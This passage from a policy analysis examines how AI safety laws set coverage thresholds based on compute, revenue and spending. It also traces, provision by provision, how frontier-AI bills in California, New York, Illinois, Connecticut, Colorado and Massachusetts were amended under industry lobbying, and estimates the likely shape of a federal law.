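| More than $500 million in annual revenue, for any company that trains AI | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Both (California's fuller duties) | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act's audit requirement | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
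| More than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

All five rules would cover OpenAI and Google. A revenue test alone works badly because it covers a high-revenue insurer and misses a low-revenue company with a powerful model.

Calder would also escape the FRONTIER Act's audits because it has earned less than $50 million. This revenue condition adds little to the spending test, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI is not the kind of startup that thresholds are meant to protect. Removing the revenue condition would make labs like Calder hire auditors without affecting ordinary startups.

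Whether the laws cover Petrel depends on how they define a developer. Both the California law and the FRONTIER Act count the original training run toward a modified model's total, so Petrel's model counts as a frontier model, at 4.01 × 10^26 operations. California's definition of a frontier developer, which CounselStack reproduces, refers to computing power that "the person has used", so Petrel can argue that it used only 10^24 operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model using enough computing power, but leaves unclear whose computing power counts. On a strict reading of that text, a 12-person company would have to publish model reports and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Sponsors could prevent this by copying California's wording.

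### Do thresholds protect incumbents?

Without an exemption, a safety law could help the largest developers by raising their rivals' costs. Exempting companies below a threshold reverses this advantage, but it might discourage a growing company from crossing the threshold, or give it a reason to sell itself to a larger one. The FRONTIER Act reduces the incentive to sell by counting a company's affiliates when applying the threshold, so a startup bought by a large developer would face the same duties as its owner.

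The added cost of crossing the threshold also seems too small to matter much. A developer that has just reached $1 billion of spending over three years spends an average of about $333 million a year. If safety frameworks and audits cost it $5 million a year, compliance would add 1.5%. The worry about incumbents is more serious for companies like Petrel, which could face legal duties without having a large budget.

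Companies could also try to stay just below a computing limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions a law would have to settle, such as whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to create artificial training data. They warn that companies could exploit the answers and that states might answer differently. Companies can also move spending between categories, but accountants have much more experience with that problem.

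### Can a fixed number last?

A computing limit covers more models every year as chips improve and budgets grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 operations. The paper projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though the 2030 figure ranges from 61 in its conservative scenario to 528 in its aggressive one. A separate forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), gives 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Epoch counts a base model and its later versions together, so a law that counted each modified version would cover more.

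This is a serious problem for bills that use computation alone. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill relies on a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, so the Energy Department could end up testing hundreds of models. The problem is smaller for the FRONTIER Act because its spending test would limit its costlier duties to a few companies, even if hundreds of models passed 10^26.

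The FRONTIER Act would also require the Commerce Department to review the limits at least every two years and let it raise them, but only Congress could lower them. The department would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which would be a reason to lower the computation limit because they let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. California's law instead requires a state agency to review its definitions every year and recommend changes. Given the history of the Sarbanes–Oxley exemption, the department is likely to use its power to raise the limits.

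*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, instead of using fixed numbers. That definition would not go out of date, but a developer might not know whether it was covered until after training, and companies would argue about which tests to use.

### Dangerous small models

The strongest objection is that a small model can be dangerous. Soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier safety bill in 2024, OpenAI released o1, which worked through problems step by step before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, even though it was almost certainly below that bill's computing limit. Giving a model more time to work on a problem can also improve its performance without further training, and a developer can run hundreds of small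 models together.

The FRONTIER Act's spending test does not solve this, because a developer's safety framework would only have to cover its frontier models. A covered company could release a small model with dangerous hacking capabilities and usually would not have to report on it. An early version of New York's bill, published by the State Senate, partly addressed this gap by also covering models trained to imitate a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could go further by regulating the company's activities as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and screens its staff.

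Neither approach would cover a small company that built a dangerous model on its own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models, and advises against relying on either company size or computation alone. A law could instead cover any model that showed dangerous abilities, whoever made it, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a developer could then avoid regulation by not testing for those abilities.

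Thresholds still seem worthwhile if the largest developers usually discover a dangerous ability first. Their reports would then give the government some warning, perhaps only a few months, before smaller companies caught up.

### Which threshold is likely

Small companies received special treatment in five of the enacted laws discussed so far: the 1999 Y2K law, Dodd–Frank, the 2011 patent law, the JOBS Act and the 2025 stablecoin law. FOSTA is a reasonable counterexample, because startup groups objected to it and got no exemption. Under Laplace's rule of succession, five successes in six cases give an estimate of 6/8, or 75%.

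An exemption for smaller companies is more likely in an AI law. The main federal safety bills and the state laws they resemble already have thresholds, and no major group is asking Congress to regulate every developer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a separate category for the most advanced systems as one of the few ideas that industry and government have mostly agreed on. The estimates below assume that by the end of 2028 Congress passes an AI safety law that puts duties on developers.

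| Form of the threshold | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Computation combined with revenue or spending | 65% |
| Computation alone | 15% |
| A category that an agency defines, with no number in the law | 10% |
| Revenue or spending alone | 5% |
| No threshold | 5% |

These are judgment calls. The combined test is clearly the most likely because the FRONTIER Act already uses it and California's developers already follow a version of it. A test based on computation alone is more plausible in a short testing clause, where Congress might also leave the definition to an agency. A law without a threshold would most likely be a liability law, like the AI LEAD Act.

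Congress might keep the threshold even after a disaster, since it widened the Sarbanes–Oxley exemption in its response to the financial crisis. It would face more pressure to lower the threshold if the accident involved a small developer or a startup's modified copy of an open-weight model. Congress would then probably extend incident reporting to more companies before it extended audits, because reporting costs little until something goes wrong.

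## What survived in the state AI safety laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI developers. Many of the companies that lobby Congress also lobbied over these laws, so these laws are the nearest available test of the patterns in the older federal statutes. Bills in Connecticut, Colorado and Massachusetts cover some of what the three laws omit.

### California's two attempts

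Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed their yearly certifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

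OpenAI opposed SB 1047 (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), while Anthropic offered to support it if Wiener changed it. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent an Assembly committee chair a detailed list of requested changes, and Wiener amended the bill three weeks later. Readers can compare the requests with those amendments, which Calvin summarized in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and with SB 53, the bill that followed in 2025.

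| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53, as enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, with some powers moved to an existing agency | No such office |
| Limit fines where no harm has occurred | Mostly adopted | Smaller fines, mainly for disclosure failures |
| Let the quality of a company's protocol count when a court decides whether it took reasonable care | Adopted | No liability clause |
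| Drop a rule requiring uniform prices for computing | Adopted | No such rule |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused | No such rule |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused | Adopted |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Partly adopted | Adopted |

Anthropic lost on some of these points in 2024 and got what it wanted a year later. That doesn't prove its letter caused the changes. Calvin, whose organization backed the bill, credited academics and open-source developers as well as companies, and several of them wanted the same things as Anthropic.

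The Assembly passed the amended bill 49–15. Elon Musk supported it and Nancy Pelosi criticized it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 that the bill was "halfway" between the original and the company's own version, and that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The company still worried that the state could issue binding rules for auditors and seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

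Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence because smaller ones might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). That objection can't fully explain the veto, since the main duties in the law he signed a year later apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That law also has much weaker enforcement than the vetoed bill and no liability clause.

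Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend a new approach, and in July 2025 Wiener rewrote SB 53 around their report. From the start, the bill included no liability for harm. Wiener ended one announcement of the new text with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A study that tracked which provisions survived, starting from the July text, would miss this concession.

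The July version still contained several duties that companies disliked. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists what Wiener then cut or narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The changes included:

- removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- lowering the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
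- raising the revenue threshold for the fuller duties from $100 million to $500 million
- taking away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer
- counting some kinds of incident only if they caused harm
- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections
- overriding local rules on frontier models

A legislative committee gave the reason for the cuts, which is better evidence of industry influence than lobbying reports provide. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee had approved the stronger version 10–0, so Wiener probably did not need the cuts to win votes there. He more likely made them to get Newsom's signature.

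Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing that it would stop rivals from abandoning safety commitments to gain an advantage, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. The bill mostly required what Anthropic already did, so the company gave up little by endorsing it. The Senate approved the final text 29–8, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29.

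One of these cuts does not appear in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. California's law counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. The bill would make developers report the theft even if no one is hurt.

### New York's second negotiation

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The RAISE Act kept more of SB 1047 than SB 53 did. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

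The bill had already lost some duties from an earlier version, including whistleblower protections and required outside audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audit requirement to months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence".

In New York, a governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with legislative leaders as a condition of signing a bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. KPMG describes the result as substantially different from the bill the legislature passed. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The main duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, instead of those that had spent $100 million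 on computing.

Hochul's version kept the 72-hour deadline and added an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, a kind of oversight that California had given up. Large developers can already register with the office. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York's legislature, like California's, approved stricter rules than the governor would sign.

### Illinois adds the audit

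Illinois lawmakers took most of their bill, SB 315, from the California and New York laws and added the audit that both had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits don't start until January 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

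OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, while trade groups lobbied hard against it. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. Such broad support is unusual for a bill that imposed a new duty and did not follow a disaster. The trade groups' opposition evidently had less influence once the two best-known companies the bill would cover had endorsed it.

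OpenAI may have supported the bill only because it left out liability. AnIntent, a blog, reports that the company had earlier backed a separate Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. The blog argues that audits only cost money, whereas liability could destroy a company. This is speculative, but it fits what happened in California, where liability disappeared before audits did.

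### Connecticut and Colorado

The Connecticut and Colorado laws mostly concern how businesses use AI, but they are relevant here because the governors of both states thought earlier versions went too far.

Connecticut's 2025 bill would have created a single set of rules for high-risk AI systems. According to CT Mirror, it passed the state Senate after a last-minute deal but collapsed when Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. In 2026 Lamont, Attorney General William Tong and Senator James Maroney developed SB 5 together. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes it as a collection of narrower duties instead of a single framework. For example, employers must disclose their use of AI in employment decisions, but they do not have to carry out risk assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). For frontier developers, the main addition is whistleblower protection.

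CCIA asked Governor Lamont to veto the bill that May. The request had little chance because Lamont had helped write the bill, and he signed it later that month. Businesses had already avoided the broad framework that he had blocked a year earlier.

SB 5 also lets users of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, sue for actual and punitive damages over violations. Parents of users who are minors can sue too. None of the frontier laws gives victims a right to sue. According to DLA Piper (2026), these may be the strictest rules on companion chatbots in the country. As with the federal sex-trafficking exception to Section 230, lawmakers were willing to allow lawsuits when the victims were easy to picture and many were children.

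A provision can be enacted and still never take effect, as happened in Colorado. The state's 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses criticized the law, and legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. xAI, Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court, and President Trump's December 2025 order added to the pressure. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law while a replacement was pending.

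A bipartisan legislative committee recommended replacing the Colorado AI Act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on May 14, 2026. It removes the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Companies must instead tell people when automated tools influence important decisions about them, and explain unfavorable results. The new law takes effect in January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

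### Massachusetts and the four-month evaluation

In Illinois, auditors check whether a developer has followed its own safety plan. But in July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate voted to have outsiders judge whether the models themselves are dangerous. The clause is in Senator Rush's amendment to a $575 million economic development package, printed in *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

Large developers would publish a risk report at least every 180 days. Outside evaluators would assess each kind of catastrophic risk, including risks from models that can automate AI research. They would have to do this within 30 days of each risk report and at least every 120 days. A developer that published a risk report only twice a year would therefore need about four evaluations a year, while one that published every four months could need only three.

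Unlike evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, these evaluators would publish their own reports, including any disagreement with the developer. The developer could still pay them, but the fee could not depend on the result. The state could not use the findings to halt a model's development.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could reduce the risks lawmakers fear. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, likened the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart (Ryan, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, 2026). Google also opposed the evaluation clause. In August, OpenAI wrote to ask the legislators negotiating the package to copy Illinois instead (Shopifreaks, *Anthropic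 backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*, 2026).

Two months later, Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden state rules on outside evaluation, including the Massachusetts clause. Anthropic may simply prefer a federal standard to a state one, but its draft would have let evaluators register without a license, while the Massachusetts clause has the attorney general set standards for them. So Anthropic's support for strict evaluation in Massachusetts is weak evidence of what it would accept from Congress.

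The clause was still undecided in early December. The House passed the package 148–2 without any rules for frontier AI, and a conference committee has had both versions since July 30. Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, is one of the six negotiators. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the bill dies if the two chambers do not agree by January 5, 2027. The House's chief negotiator has warned that lawmakers may not finish all 12 bills in conference.

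The clause has about a 15% chance of becoming law this session, assuming a 60% chance that the negotiators finish in time and a 25% chance that they keep it. Both assumptions are judgment calls. The 25% is lower than the 33% estimated earlier for clauses that divide an industry's largest companies, because the House did not ask for this clause and Governor Maura Healey did not propose it.

### The record, provision by provision

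For each of the six bills that reached a governor, the table compares the first public version that contained AI duties with the final text. For SB 1047, the final text is the bill that Newsom vetoed, and for Colorado it is the 2026 replacement. Because Illinois borrowed most of its text, a clause there counts as kept if it is about as strong as the clause it was based on. The four frontier bills all exempted smaller developers from their main duties, so the table leaves that exemption out.

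| Provision | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut SB 5 | Colorado AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety or risk plans | Kept | Weakened | Kept | Kept | Absent | Dropped |
| Reports of safety incidents | Kept | Weakened | Kept | Kept | Absent | Absent |
| Outside audits | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Absent | Absent |
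| Whistleblower protection | Weakened | Weakened | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Absent |
| Duty of reasonable care | Weakened | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Kept | Absent | Dropped | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Ability to shut a model down | Kept | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Right of injured people to sue | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Kept | Absent |
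| Fines of $10 million or more | Weakened | Dropped | Dropped | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The first two rows match predictions based on the federal statutes. All three frontier laws include safety plans and incident reports in some form, and the earlier estimate for both was 80%. Companies accepted duties to disclose but defeated every clause that would have let a state keep a model off the market, and the bill that kept the most of its strict provisions failed.

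The state laws follow the federal pattern less closely on liability. Companies won at least partial liability protection in eight of the ten federal attempts, but none of the three frontier laws limits ordinary injury claims. Developers mostly settled for keeping new liability out of the laws, which was also the most likely outcome in the federal estimates.

Every successful safety law in the federal record followed a disaster or scandal, but these three states acted without one. The most likely reason is that most of the duties cost little to meet, since they mainly made the largest developers' existing practices compulsory. Carmakers in 1966 and critical infrastructure owners in 2012 faced much larger changes.

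### Why audits came back

Audits were in the bill that Newsom vetoed, and negotiators removed them from the next two bills. They became law in the third state, with the support of two companies that would be audited. Audits therefore survived in one of three enacted laws, and the rule of succession gives them a 40% chance of surviving in the next one, compared with the 55% estimated earlier for a federal law. Three cases are too few to show which figure is more accurate, and the order of the results, with audits surviving only in the latest law, matters at least as much as the average.

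This is partly because the audit duty became narrower. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have written binding rules for auditors, who would have checked compliance with a vague standard of reasonable care. Under the Illinois law, auditors check whether a company followed its own published plan. In 2024, Anthropic objected mainly to auditors enforcing uncertain standards, which the Illinois law largely avoids.

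The mild Illinois audit law was also useful to OpenAI. Within seven weeks of Pritzker signing it, OpenAI held it up as the model in response to a stricter proposal in Massachusetts. Carmakers similarly sought a single standard in the 1960s, but they turned to Washington for it, while OpenAI asked the states to copy one another. This doesn't show that OpenAI supported the Illinois law for that purpose, since a company can support a rule on its merits and later find it convenient.

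The desire to raise rivals' costs is a weak explanation here, because Illinois requires audits only of companies that can easily afford them.

### Why states may mislead about Congress

Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in all six states, an advantage they will not have in Washington. That difference matters more than the state votes suggest. SB 53 had the support of 29 of 40 senators in its final Senate vote, enough to meet a three-fifths threshold, and most Illinois Republicans supported SB 315. But sponsors had already removed the most contested clauses from SB 53 before its final vote, and the minority could not use a filibuster to demand further changes.

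The governors in these states were also easier to bargain with than the president is likely to be. Newsom, Hochul and Lamont each rejected or rewrote a strict bill and then signed a milder one, so they could tell sponsors what they would accept. Trump opposes new guardrails, which leaves sponsors much less room to negotiate. A president who wanted a narrow law could also get a strict bill softened, but more likely by threatening a veto early than by rewriting a finished bill.

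State legislators copy from one another, so the state laws are weaker evidence than their number suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, citing laws and bills from five states. But the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 2630*, a bill from October 2025, repeats California's definition of a critical safety incident nearly word for word. If the three frontier laws were independent, the survival of safety frameworks in all three would put their chance of surviving again at 80%. If New York and Illinois mostly followed California, there is only one case, and the estimate falls to 67%.

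The states that passed AI safety laws were also the most willing to regulate. Utah's transparency bill, which the White House fought, failed, and Michigan's frontier bill has not become law. A federal law would have to satisfy members of Congress from states like Utah as well as California.

A federal law could be stricter because Congress could offer developers an override of state laws in exchange for accepting audits. Developers in Illinois accepted audits without one, since a state cannot protect a company from other states' laws. A federal audit requirement would also add little cost, because a developer that hires an auditor for Illinois in 2028 could probably use much of the same work to meet it.
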